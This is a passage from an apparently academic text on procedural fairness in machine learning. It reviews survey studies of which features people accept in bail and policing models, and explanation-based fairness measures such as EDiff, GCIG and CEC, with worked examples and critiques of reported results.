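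The rule penalizes models that use many features. If 95% of people accept each of 30 features, and their objections are unrelated, only about 21% will accept the whole list. In practice, people who object to one feature tend to object to similar ones, so more than 21% would accept the list. A court could also improve its score by describing its features more vaguely, since fewer people may well object to "personal circumstances" than to rent arrears and a recent divorce.

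### What the crowd workers accepted

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 200 American workers for each of two datasets, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first dataset has nine features and covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The second has 30 features and covers the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme, where the task was to predict whether a person the police stopped was carrying an illegal weapon. The researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined.

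For the Florida data, the answers fell into three groups. Workers were happiest with prior offences and the current charge, less happy with juvenile offences, and least happy with age, sex and race, with race last. In New York, suspicion of a violent crime ranked near the top, "acting furtively" came lower and race was again last. Whether people have a choice about a feature explains much of this ordering, but not all. People don't choose how they look, yet fitting a suspect's description scored well, presumably because it bears so directly on whether to stop someone.

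The order was consistent across the three questions, although acceptance rose when a feature improved accuracy and fell sharply when it increased disparity. Workers' own race and gender made little difference. Similarly, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white respondents' ratings of the fair algorithm for bail decisions, or between men's and other respondents' ratings of the fair algorithm for hiring.

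Politics made more difference. Very conservative workers accepted more features than very liberal ones, and liberals withdrew their acceptance much more readily when a feature increased disparity. A county could therefore get a different list of permitted features by surveying different people. The researchers don't claim that crowd workers are the right people to ask, and their method would work equally well with judges or former defendants. Part of the appeal of a survey is that it gives people some say in the procedure, as Leventhal's representativeness rule requires, so the choice of respondents matters. The appeal is weak if they have little in common with the people the court will score.

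### Choosing features under a limit

A court that adopts this approach will want the most accurate model that enough people accept. If $S$ is a set of features and $t$ the largest share of people whose objections the court will tolerate, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \text{accuracy}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \text{fairness}(S) \le t.$$

With nine features there are $2^9 = 512$ possible sets, and the researchers trained a model on each. With 30 there are over a billion, so for New York they trained models only on sets drawn from the 16 most informative features, 65,536 models in all.

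A feature never loses more people in a larger set than it does alone, so adding up the separate losses gives an upper limit on the combined loss. In the example, prior offences, the current charge and age lose 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 separately, a total of 0.7, but only 0.6 together. An algorithm can use limits like this to build a good set without trying every combination. It also helps that the tenth feature usually adds less accuracy than the first. This pattern holds only roughly, so the method has no strict guarantee, but its results were very close to the best possible wherever the researchers could check them.

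The Florida results show how a limit on objections affects accuracy. If the court tolerates no objections, the model can't use any features. As the limit loosens, the model first adds prior offences, and accuracy jumps. It then adds details of the charge and juvenile felonies, which improve accuracy only a little. When the limit reaches 0.55, the best set of features becomes just prior offences and age, and accuracy jumps again. Adding more features after that hardly helps.

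Age is informative and unpopular, so the court has to choose. At a limit of 0.55, only 45% of respondents need to accept the whole model. A court that insisted on majority support would have to give up age and the accuracy that comes with it. Nothing in the method can determine whether it should insist, because the researchers leave $t$ open. (In both datasets the widely accepted features also produced smaller gaps in error rates between white and non-white people, although the researchers don't expect this to hold in general.)

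Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, penalize unfairness instead of setting a limit on it. Their "unfairness weight" sets how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy when a program decides whether to add another feature. In the simplest version, the program multiplies the increase in unfairness by the weight and subtracts the result from the gain in accuracy. If age adds 3 points of accuracy and 4 points of unfairness, the program includes age at a weight of 0.5, for a net benefit of 1 point, but excludes it at a weight of 1, which would leave a net loss of 1 point.

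They tested the method on four datasets with three types of model and six definitions of unfairness. In most combinations, a higher weight reduced unfairness and made the program less likely to choose sensitive features. In a few, unfairness was low to begin with, and the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy. This method takes less work than a survey, but it doesn't measure which features people accept. The six definitions are statistical, so a feature that everyone found intrusive would stay in the model if it didn't increase unfairness by those definitions.

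### Why people object

A second study, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), looked for the reasons behind people's answers. It surveyed 196 crowd workers and 380 people who roughly matched the American population. Respondents read that judges in Broward County use a computer program to help decide who gets bail. They then used a seven-point scale to rate ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, each with a sample question such as "Do you think that a hungry person has a right to steal?" The crowd workers answered as follows, with the remainder neutral.

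| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
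| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

More than half the workers rejected five of the ten features, and none of those five is race or sex. A court that deleted only protected attributes would still use a good deal of information that most of the workers consider unfair to use.

The percentages also limit how high a model can score on the acceptance measure. A model that used all ten features could score at most 0.21, because only 21% of people accept the use of education. A model that used only current charges and the defendant's own record would score between 0.89 and 0.94. The lower figure assumes that the 5% who don't accept the first feature and the 6% who don't accept the second don't overlap. Adding substance abuse would lower the range to between 0.57 and 0.68.

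The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain the ratings:

- whether the feature is relevant to the decision
- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is private
- whether the person can change it by choice
- whether it causes the behaviour that the court wants to predict
- whether using it could start a vicious cycle
- whether using it could harm a protected group
- whether membership of a protected group could cause it

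In a pilot survey, respondents gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers. A simple model used a respondent's ratings of the eight properties to predict whether that person would call a feature fair. It was right about 88% of the time for the crowd workers and 87% for the broader sample. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the crowd workers' answers. The two properties that concern protected groups made no significant contribution to the predictions. This finding calls for caution because the list of features included neither race nor sex, so people had less reason to think about discrimination.

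Because one formula worked for most respondents, the researchers concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts. Two people may agree that a court should ignore anything that doesn't cause crime, yet disagree about whether having friends with criminal records causes crime. If the researchers are right, better data could settle some disputes that seem moral.

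This seems too hopeful, because respondents disagreed most about causes, especially whether group membership causes a feature and whether using it would harm a protected group. Building a causal graph requires answering those questions, and the insurance example showed how hard it can be to settle them with data. People may also reason backwards. Someone who dislikes questions about school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason, in which case the ratings would predict judgments of fairness well without causing them. Asking about fairness barely changed the overall spread of property ratings, but that check compared whole groups of respondents, so it can't show in which direction any one person was reasoning.

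### What people accept once they know the consequences

If people's judgements about fairness depend on their beliefs about the facts, new facts should change those judgements. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) cites an early survey of 100 crowd workers by Grgić-Hlača's group. In it, 21% thought it fair to use race in assessing defendants, but 42% thought it fair if using race made predictions more accurate. For gender, acceptance rose from 26% to 55%.

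Nyarko and colleagues then ran an experiment in July 2020 with 1,009 people who matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each chose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial, one that ignored race and one that used it. Half answered the same question about gender. Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred the tool that ignored race, most of them strongly, and 65% preferred the one that ignored gender.

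Others first read a short summary of some experts' argument that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go. By this argument, three arrests indicate less danger when the defendant is Black, so a tool that ignores race overestimates his risk. After reading this, people were on average close to neutral, and the researchers could no longer detect a preference for the tool that ignored race. A similar passage about women's lower rates of violence had a smaller effect. The results were much the same for 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers, even though lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of ignoring race on principle.

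A third group saw numbers instead. The tool that ignored race always released half of all defendants, while the tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, depending on the version. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants that tool would release. When the share was below half, people answered almost the same way as those who had received no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people assume by default that using race will hurt Black defendants, and that many want tools to ignore race to protect them.

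Another plausible reading is that some respondents came to see race as a way to interpret evidence correctly, which is a reason about process. The passage argued that arrest records are misleading, and many of the people who then chose the tool that used race wrote about better predictions. Only two clearly gave the higher release rate for Black defendants as their reason, and the numbers alone never changed support as much as the passage did. But the passage gave only one side and described ignoring race as discrimination. A passage of the same length about how governments have misused racial categories might have reversed its effect.

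When people are asked only "Is it fair to use race?", they answer partly by guessing what the court will do with race, so their answers do not measure a fixed principle. The second and third measures partly allow for this, but neither covers a feature that reduces disparity. Grgić-Hlača's framework could include a fourth question about such features, and this evidence suggests race would score much higher on it than when people are asked about race without conditions. But opinions shift only to a limited extent. In a study by Harrison and colleagues that the experimenters cite, people generally preferred a model that ignored race, even if it led to unequal accuracy or unequal rates of bail. They were split only when the alternative equalised false-positive rates.

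### Seeing the features at work

In surveys like these, people judge features in the abstract. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how people respond when they see which features a model uses. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide, with a model's recommendation, whether each described a professor or a teacher. One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's recommendation.

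The highlights came from two models. One could use only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same recommendation, so participants in all three groups received identical advice.

People who saw the job-related words rated the fairness of the model's procedures 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw the gendered words rated it 2.54. Participants who considered the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair. But distrust didn't help them find the mistakes, because they rejected more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones. Average accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant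 difference. Participants would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation, since the model was right about 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%.

On the acceptance view, the ratings make sense. One model judged people by gendered words, and someone can reasonably object to that even if the other model gives the same advice. But the other model's job-related words concealed its stereotyped mistakes. Both models wrongly labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors, and participants who saw the job-related words were more inclined to go along with such stereotypes. Without highlights, participants mistook women professors for teachers more often than they did men professors, by 19 percentage points. The gap widened when job-related words were highlighted and fell to about 10 points when gendered words were. It fell because participants made different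 mistakes, labelling more men professors as teachers.

People also cannot object to what they don't recognise. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations help people detect direct bias but not bias that works through proxies. Acceptance surveys have the same problem. A driver who is happy for an insurer to use driving hours may not realise that they are partly a proxy for sex.

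General impressions of fairness are even easier to shift. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a university course. Some participants read that a person had decided and others that a machine had. The explanations ranged from none, to a statement only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, to an account of how the rules applied to the individual case.

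Individual reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and they helped automated decisions more, which largely closed the gap between the two. Other evidence is mixed. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites one study in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and another in which it had no significant effect. An official could therefore try to make a system seem fairer by explaining it better, without changing its features. This is a reason to ask people about each feature separately, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do, because answers about the whole procedure may mostly reflect how well someone has presented it.

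### Disliked features in an even-handed model

Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. They trained a model on the Florida data with race among its inputs. By their own measure, which compares importance scores for similar people in different groups, the model used its inputs in much the same way for Black defendants and others, and race didn't clearly shift its predictions for or against either group. Most people in the surveys would still reject this model because it uses race. Wang and colleagues add that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for every new task, and likely to give different answers in different populations. The split between liberals and conservatives supports the last point.

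The reply is that people object to more than unequal treatment. Suppose a court asks every defendant how many of their friends have ever been arrested, and gives the answer the same weight for everybody. Everyone is treated alike, but two thirds of the crowd workers thought it unfair to use such information. A defendant who thinks the question is irrelevant or invades their privacy is objecting to the feature itself, and comparing groups can't answer that objection.

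Wang and colleagues used a version of the acceptance idea to test their measure. They needed some models that were fair by construction, so they trained these only on "fair features". Without a survey of which features people accept, they chose features with little correlation to the protected attribute. This takes much less work than asking people, but it only addresses the concern that a feature may act as a proxy for that attribute. For example, a defendant's answers about feeling lonely might have no correlation with race and still strike most people as irrelevant to bail.

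The objection is stronger where everyone accepts the feature and the dispute is about its weight. The car insurer's two premiums, $10 + 3x$ and $12 + 2x$, both depend only on driving hours. If 80% of customers think it fair to use driving hours, scoring only the features in the formula would give both premiums 0.8, although the first charges £3 for an hour that costs the insurer £2. The official definition can even rank the first premium higher, because it counts every feature used to train a model, and the insurer had to include sex in the training data to work out that the right charge was £2. If only 30% of customers accept the use of sex, the corrected premium scores at most 0.3, while the one that uses driving hours as a stand-in for sex still scores 0.8.

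## Giving features the same importance in every group

An insurer's customers might all agree that it is fair to base prices on driving hours, but still object if an extra hour raised the price more for men than for women. The equal-importance rule addresses this objection by requiring each feature to matter equally for comparable people in different groups. Our first bank breaks this rule because it uses separate formulas for men and women.

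### Why the reasons should match

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025) defend the rule in *Explanation Difference* by pointing to incentives. Their example resembles our first pair of applicants, except that the model also counts debt more heavily against the woman. A woman who learns how this model works has reason to avoid debt and stay in education, even if she earns less as a result. These weights may be there to offset an existing bias, but they could make it worse in the long run.

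They accept that some difference in treatment between groups may be necessary to correct for social bias, but they think it should be the smallest difference that achieves fair results. This is weaker than the rule I stated, and it leaves open how small the difference must be.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, reduce the position to one equation. Write $E(X)$ for the explanation of a decision about person $X$, $A$ for the protected attribute and $X_{rel}$ for the features relevant to the task. Then for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

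$$P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{rel}=x, A=a\big) = P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{rel}=x, A=b\big).$$

Among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the range of explanations should be the same in each group. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, so someone has to decide which features are proxies before anyone can apply the rule. For example, an auditor should compare men and women who drive the same number of hours if driving hours are relevant, but should match people on something else if driving hours are a proxy for sex.

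The rule also doesn't determine the right weight for a feature. The car insurer could charge everyone $10+3x$ or charge everyone $12+2x$, and either would comply, because men and women would pay the same amount for the same hours.

### Matching similar people across groups

Wang and colleagues turn their definition of procedural fairness into a measure called GPF-FAE, short for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. For example, it compares men and women as follows.

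1. Pick 50 men at random from the test data (records that the model didn't see in training) and pair each with the woman whose features are closest to his. Then pick 50 women and pair each with the closest man.
2. Compute the importance scores, normally with SHAP, for all 100 men and 100 women.
3. Measure how far the men's scores differ, as a set, from the women's.
4. Check whether a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

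The third step uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a function $k$ that rates the similarity of two people's importance scores. The rating is 1 if the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

$$MMD^2 = \overline{k}(\text{man},\text{man}) + \overline{k}(\text{woman},\text{woman}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{man},\text{woman}),$$

where the bar means an average over all such pairs of people. If a typical man's scores are as close to a woman's as to another man's, the terms cancel out.

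Suppose every pair looks like our first two applicants. Each man scores 6.5 for income and 3.5 for schooling, and each woman scores 3.5 for income and 6.5 for schooling. All the men have the same scores, as do all the women, so the first two terms are both 1. If $k$ is 0.2 for a man and a woman, $MMD^2$ is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. A bank with a single formula would give the men and women identical scores, and $MMD^2$ would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

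Comparing average scores would be simpler but could miss large differences between the groups. Among applicants whose incomes average £50,000, men's and women's income scores both average zero, because the positive scores of people above the average cancel the negative scores of people below it. But the men's scores are more spread out, and MMD detects differences in spread as well as in averages.

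In the fourth step, a program randomly splits the 200 sets of scores into two groups of 100, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original one. Wang and colleagues call a model fair if the p-value exceeds 0.05, and they also use the p-value as the model's rating, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

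A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the difference. When the researchers varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500, ratings of fair models hardly changed, but the measure detected unfair models reliably only with a reasonably large number of pairs. They chose 100 pairs as a compromise between reliability and computing time.

#### How well the measure works

To validate the measure, Wang and colleagues built a fair and an unfair neural network for each of nine datasets. One dataset was synthetic, and the other eight were real, on topics such as income, credit, law school and reoffending. The fair networks used only features that had little correlation with the protected attribute. For the unfair networks, the researchers made sure that the attribute's importance scores pointed in opposite directions for the two groups.

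The researchers had to resample four datasets to give the advantaged group more favourable outcomes. On the reoffending and law school data, they trained the networks to widen the gap between groups slightly. Ordinary networks on those two datasets had ratings of 0.62 and 0.42, so they passed without repair.

The measure clearly separated the fair networks from the unfair ones. It rated the fair networks 0.94 or higher on eight of the nine datasets and the unfair networks 0.012 or lower on all nine. But these were extreme cases, and the researchers used importance scores both to select the unfair networks and to detect them, so this test might not reveal whether the scores were misleading.

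Another experiment avoids the problem by using logistic regression models, which have one visible weight per feature. The researchers raised the weight on the protected attribute by hand through 50 values, starting from zero, so they knew the models were getting less fair without having to trust an importance score. On every dataset, the rating fell as the weight rose. SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave almost the same ratings, which is reassuring but not surprising, because these methods differ least on simple models like these.

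The fair network for German credit was the exception, with a rating of only 0.525. That dataset has 1,000 records, of which 200 were in the test set, so many of the 100 "similar" pairs weren't very similar. When the researchers drew pairs from all 1,000 records, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the rating rose to 0.708. They recommend drawing pairs from at least 1,000 records.

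A small lender may not have that many. In that case, they suggest generating artificial people who resemble the other group and using the closest one as the match. This gave more accurate ratings on the German data. They still prefer real matches when there are enough, because a generated applicant may have a combination of features that no real applicant has.

#### Finding the features responsible, and removing them

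To find out which features make a model unfair, Wang and colleagues run the same test on each feature's scores separately and flag any feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less. On the synthetic data, the test flagged the protected attribute and its proxy in every run. On Adult, a dataset of American incomes from the 1994 census, it always flagged sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife", but flagged working hours and race only in some runs.

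They tested two repairs on the unfair networks. The simpler one drops the flagged features and retrains the network, which cost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on average and 2.0 at worst. The other keeps the existing network and continues training it with a penalty:

$$L' = L + \alpha \sum_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(i)}}\right|.$$

Here $L$ is the usual measure of prediction error, $k$ runs over the flagged features and $i$ over the $m$ people in the training data. The penalty is large if a small change in a flagged feature would change the error a lot, so the network learns to respond less to those features. Performance fell by 1.8 points on average, but the repaired network stays closer to the original, and the user can choose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$. Very high values of $\alpha$ ruined the predictions.

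Both repairs made the ratings much better, but testing features one at a time can flag the wrong ones. Suppose our first bank's applicants come in the three kinds of pair from earlier, with the second and third equally common. Income scores 6.5, 13 and −6.5 for the men and 3.5, 7 and −3.5 for the women, so with enough pairs the test would flag income. It would flag schooling for the same reason. Sex scores 0, 4.5 and −4.5 for the men and 0, −4.5 and 4.5 for the women. Both groups have the same set of scores, so the test would not flag sex. The first repair would then delete income and schooling and keep sex, the one feature that caused the problem.

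### Changing one person's sex

No pair of real people is ever identical. Germino and colleagues avoid matching altogether by comparing each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. Their measure, Explanation Difference or EDiff, adds up the absolute changes in the importance scores and averages the totals over everyone in the data:

$$EDiff = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\big|\phi_j(x_i \mid \text{man}) - \phi_j(x_i \mid \text{woman})\big|.$$

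Suppose that income, education and debt score 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 for an applicant entered as a man, and 0.1, 0.5 and −0.1 for the same applicant entered as a woman. Both sets of scores add up to 0.5, so the model's output is the same. The income and education scores each differ by 0.4 and the debt scores are equal, so EDiff is 0.8. Without the absolute values, the differences would cancel and EDiff would be zero.

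The sum includes the protected attribute's own score. For our first bank, the applicant with £60,000 and 16 years of schooling has an EDiff of 6 points, 3 from income and 3 from schooling. The applicant with £70,000 and 12 years has an EDiff of 18 points, including 9 from sex.

EDiff tests how a model uses the protected attribute directly. A model without that attribute among its inputs gets a perfect score of zero, because changing the attribute has no effect on the model. The car insurer's $10+3x$ therefore scores zero, even though part of what it charges for driving is really a charge for being a man.

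#### Training with three aims

Germino and colleagues also use EDiff to train neural networks. The quantity that training tries to reduce has three equally weighted parts:

$$L_{total} = L_{F1} + L_{SP} + L_{EDiff}.$$

The first part is the accuracy loss, which is 1 minus F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of good applicants whom the model approves). The second part is the difference between the groups' approval rates, and the third is EDiff.

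EDiff isn't enough on its own, because a model that gives everyone the same answer regardless of their features has an EDiff of zero. Such a model also has equal approval rates, so adding the second part doesn't rule it out. Only the first part trains the network to distinguish between applicants. The second part is included because a network can give features the same importance in every group and still reproduce social biases in the data.

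Recalculating SHAP scores at each stage of training would take far too long, so the researchers train a second network, FastSHAP, to estimate the scores in one step, and update both networks together. They also calculate EDiff on only 5% of the records at first, then on 10%, 20% and 50%. This cut processing time by 66% on average, with little effect on the results.

The researchers compared their method with five established fairness methods on nine datasets. The best method depends on how much weight someone gives to F1, equal approval rates and EDiff, so they considered every way of dividing the weight among the three. Their method was best under 59% of the weightings on average, and the runner-up was best under 17%.

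This result is less impressive than it looks. The five rivals were designed to produce fair results, so only one method in the comparison was designed to reduce EDiff. The comparison also left out an ordinary network trained for F1 alone, which would probably have ranked first under many of the weightings that put accuracy first. On F1, the ordinary network's average rank among nine methods was 2.06, compared with 4.11 for the method with all three aims. That method therefore gives up some accuracy, though ranks don't measure how much.

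Germino and colleagues also rated all nine methods on GPF-FAE. The network trained for all three aims had the best average rank, although its training never used that measure. A network trained for EDiff alone ranked first on EDiff and next to last on GPF-FAE, so two measures of the same ideal can rate the same model very differently. This is possibly because the EDiff-only network was so poor at telling applicants apart that all its importance scores were small. Small scores keep EDiff low whatever their pattern, but a test that compares the patterns could still find a difference.

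### Comparing a person with each group's average

Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) changes the reference input a person is compared with while keeping the person's own features fixed. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) first calculate the average features of each group among people with the same true label, such as men who repaid and women who repaid. They then compute one applicant's integrated gradients twice, using each average as the reference input. One set of scores shows what distinguishes the applicant from a typical man who repaid, and the other shows what distinguishes them from a typical woman who repaid.

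Each set of scores is a list of numbers, or vector. Popoola and Sheppard scale both vectors to length 1, so that only the relative importance of the features matters. They then measure the distance between the two vectors. During training, they penalise the average distance, along with prediction error and a gap in error rates. They call the whole training method FairX.

To see what the penalty discourages, suppose a bank scores everybody with one formula, which gives 0.5 points per £1,000 of income and 2.5 points per year of schooling. Men who repay earn £55,000 on average and women who repay earn £45,000, and both groups average 14 years of schooling. An applicant earns £60,000 and has 16 years of schooling.

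- Measured from the average man, income scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and schooling scores 5. Scaled to length 1, these become 0.45 and 0.89.
- Measured from the average woman, income scores 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and schooling scores 5, which become 0.83 and 0.55.

The distance between the two is about 0.51, although the bank weighs income identically for men and women. The whole difference comes from the reference inputs. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard show that for a linear model with weights $w$, and without the scaling, the penalty is

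$$\sum_j \big(w_j\,(b_{1j} - b_{0j})\big)^2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the two groups' averages. It discourages a model from relying on any feature whose typical value differs between groups with the same label.

The survey says such reliance has no legitimate predictive justification, which seems too strong, since income may well help predict repayment in both groups. In the insurance example (leaving the label aside), men drive 2 hours more than women on average, so the squared terms are 36 for $10+3x$ and 16 for $12+2x$. Unlike the other measures in this section, GCIG gives the better premium a better score here, but a premium that ignored driving altogether would score best.

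On all four datasets, the method reduced GCIG by about two thirds or more with almost no change in F1.

| Dataset | GCIG, ordinary network | GCIG, FairX | F1, ordinary network | F1, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Adult (income) | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

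The COMPAS results in the table may be unreliable. In a separate experiment on the same data, the ordinary network had a GCIG of only 0.030, and the full method reduced it to 0.023, a fall of 24% compared with 82% in the table. The F1 of 0.967 is also hard to believe for a forecast of reoffending. Wang and colleagues' networks were right about 68% of the time on a version of the data with the same number of defendants, so one of the inputs here may have revealed the outcome. The Adult and bank marketing results don't have these problems, so they are better evidence that the penalty works as intended.

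#### The same idea in medical images

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, penalised a closely related quantity in medical networks that turn an image into a list of internal features and add up each feature's contribution to get a score. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the gap between a group's average score and the overall average equals the sum of the corresponding gaps in each feature's contribution. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. In lending, for example, if income gave men who repay 5 more points than average and schooling gave them 5 fewer, their average score would equal the overall average.

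The researchers therefore penalised the absolute size of each gap as well as the total. They trained 960 models to recognise malignant skin lesions or glaucoma, with sex as the protected attribute for skin lesions and race for glaucoma. Adding the penalty to three existing fairness methods shrank the gaps in contributions by 42.5% to 82%. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on sick patients and accuracy on healthy patients, changed by at most 0.40 points.

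This is encouraging about the method's trade-offs, but the network's internal features have no names. A doctor could learn that feature 212 counts more for one group without knowing what that feature represents. The method also compares group averages without trying to find similar patients.

Some models may come close to meeting the rule without special training. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) uses heat maps to show which areas of an eye photograph influenced a model that screens for damage from diabetes. Consistency across ethnic groups was 0.89 to 0.92 with one mapping technique and 0.85 to 0.88 with another, where higher numbers mean more similar maps. The calculation covered only images that the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the maps are also similar when the model is wrong.

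### Matching people on merit

Popoola and Sheppard proposed a different measure, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions. It again compares pairs of real people but matches them more selectively.

They reject the method of flipping the attribute, because it can create people who hardly exist. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, changing an applicant's race without changing the postcode may produce a combination that almost never occurs. Matching on every feature isn't ideal either, because some of the features are proxies. Their procedure is therefore:

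1. Choose the financial features. These must reflect ability to repay, be legal to use and not be strong proxies for the protected attribute. Income and credit score normally qualify, but a home address doesn't.
2. For each applicant, find the person in the other group who is closest on the financial features and has the same true label. A distance limit can exclude poor matches.
3. Compute integrated gradients for both people from one reference input, the average person with the first applicant's label and group.
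4. Scale both sets of scores to length 1, take the distance between them and halve it, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

In symbols, for an applicant $x$, a match $\tilde{x}$ and a reference input $b$,

$$CEC(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{IG(x;b)}{\|IG(x;b)\|} - \frac{IG(\tilde{x};b)}{\|IG(\tilde{x};b)\|}\right\|.$$

Requiring the same true label is meant to ensure that the two people were equally good risks. As Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge, lenders know only whether the people they approved went on to repay, so the label isn't a perfect guide.

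Using a single reference input can change which applicant appears to get more credit. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group that averages $50,000, while the match earns $62,000 and belongs to a group that averages $55,000. The applicant is $10,000 above their group's average and the match is $7,000 above theirs, so the match appears to get less credit for a higher income. If both are measured from $50,000, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it, and the $2,000 difference reflects their actual incomes. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that separate reference inputs make such a comparison invalid as a measure of fairness. Their argument also counts against GCIG, which depends on separate reference inputs by design.

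For our first bank, suppose the average man who repays has an income of £50,000 and 14 years of schooling, and use him as the starting point for comparing the first two applicants. The male applicant scores 8 for income and 2 for schooling. The female applicant scores 5 for each, because the path from the average man to her passes through a blend of the bank's two formulas. After scaling, his scores are 0.97 and 0.24, and hers are both 0.71. The distance between them is 0.53, so CEC is about 0.27.

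#### Four regimes

An auditor can use matched pairs to check separately whether two people got the same decision and whether the model relied on the same reasons for both. Popoola and Sheppard name the four combinations as follows.

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | A: fully fair | B: hidden bias |
| **Different decision** | C: outcome unfair | D: severely unfair |

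Our first pair of applicants belongs in regime B and our second pair in regime D. Regime B is the one that interests Popoola and Sheppard most, because a comparison of decisions can't detect it. (They also argue that it breaks American lending law.)

The names overstate how unfair the categories are. Matched applicants are rarely identical, so a single formula can put two people with slightly different incomes on opposite sides of the cut-off. That pair would be in regime C, "outcome unfair", even though the bank treated them alike. The share of people in regime B also depends on how large a difference in scores counts as different reasoning.

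#### Results on credit, income and mortgages

Popoola and Sheppard trained networks to simultaneously reduce prediction error, gaps in error rates and the square of CEC. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as someone who repaid, than to a randomly chosen negative one.

| Dataset | CEC | Share in regime B | F1 | AUC |
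|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, by sex | 0.559 → 0.208 | 68% → 17% | 0.826 → 0.815 | 0.735 → 0.693 |
| Adult income, by sex | 0.478 → 0.083 | 68% → 1% | 0.678 → 0.656 | 0.907 → 0.876 |
| US mortgages 2024, by race | 0.360 → 0.159 | 51% → 1% | 0.989 → 0.968 | 0.998 → 0.995 |

The reductions in CEC are large, and on Adult income, regime B almost disappears. Most of the improvement came from the CEC penalty. On German credit, adding only a penalty for unequal error rates left CEC almost unchanged. For mortgages, the paper's discussion gives a final CEC of 0.26, but its results table gives 0.159.

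The starting figures probably exaggerate how much bias there was to remove. On German credit, Popoola and Sheppard matched people on seven features, including the size and length of the loan, age and number of dependants. They did not match on the other 13, which include credit history and savings. A man who has always paid on time could therefore be matched with a woman who has missed payments, and the explanations for any sensible model's decisions about them would differ. Pairs like this may make up much of the 68% in regime B.

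The same problem affects training. The penalty discourages the use of any feature on which matched people differ, and in the German credit dataset that includes credit history. A lender could avoid this by adding credit history to the list of financial features, so the choice of list affects both how biased a model appears and how the penalty changes it.

Results on synthetic data, where the true label depended only on the financial features, support this reading. The ordinary network had a CEC of 0.293. Training reduced this only to 0.275 and left 30% of people in regime B. Popoola and Sheppard accept that imperfect matching contributes to any CEC score, so zero isn't a realistic target.

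#### Stable explanations

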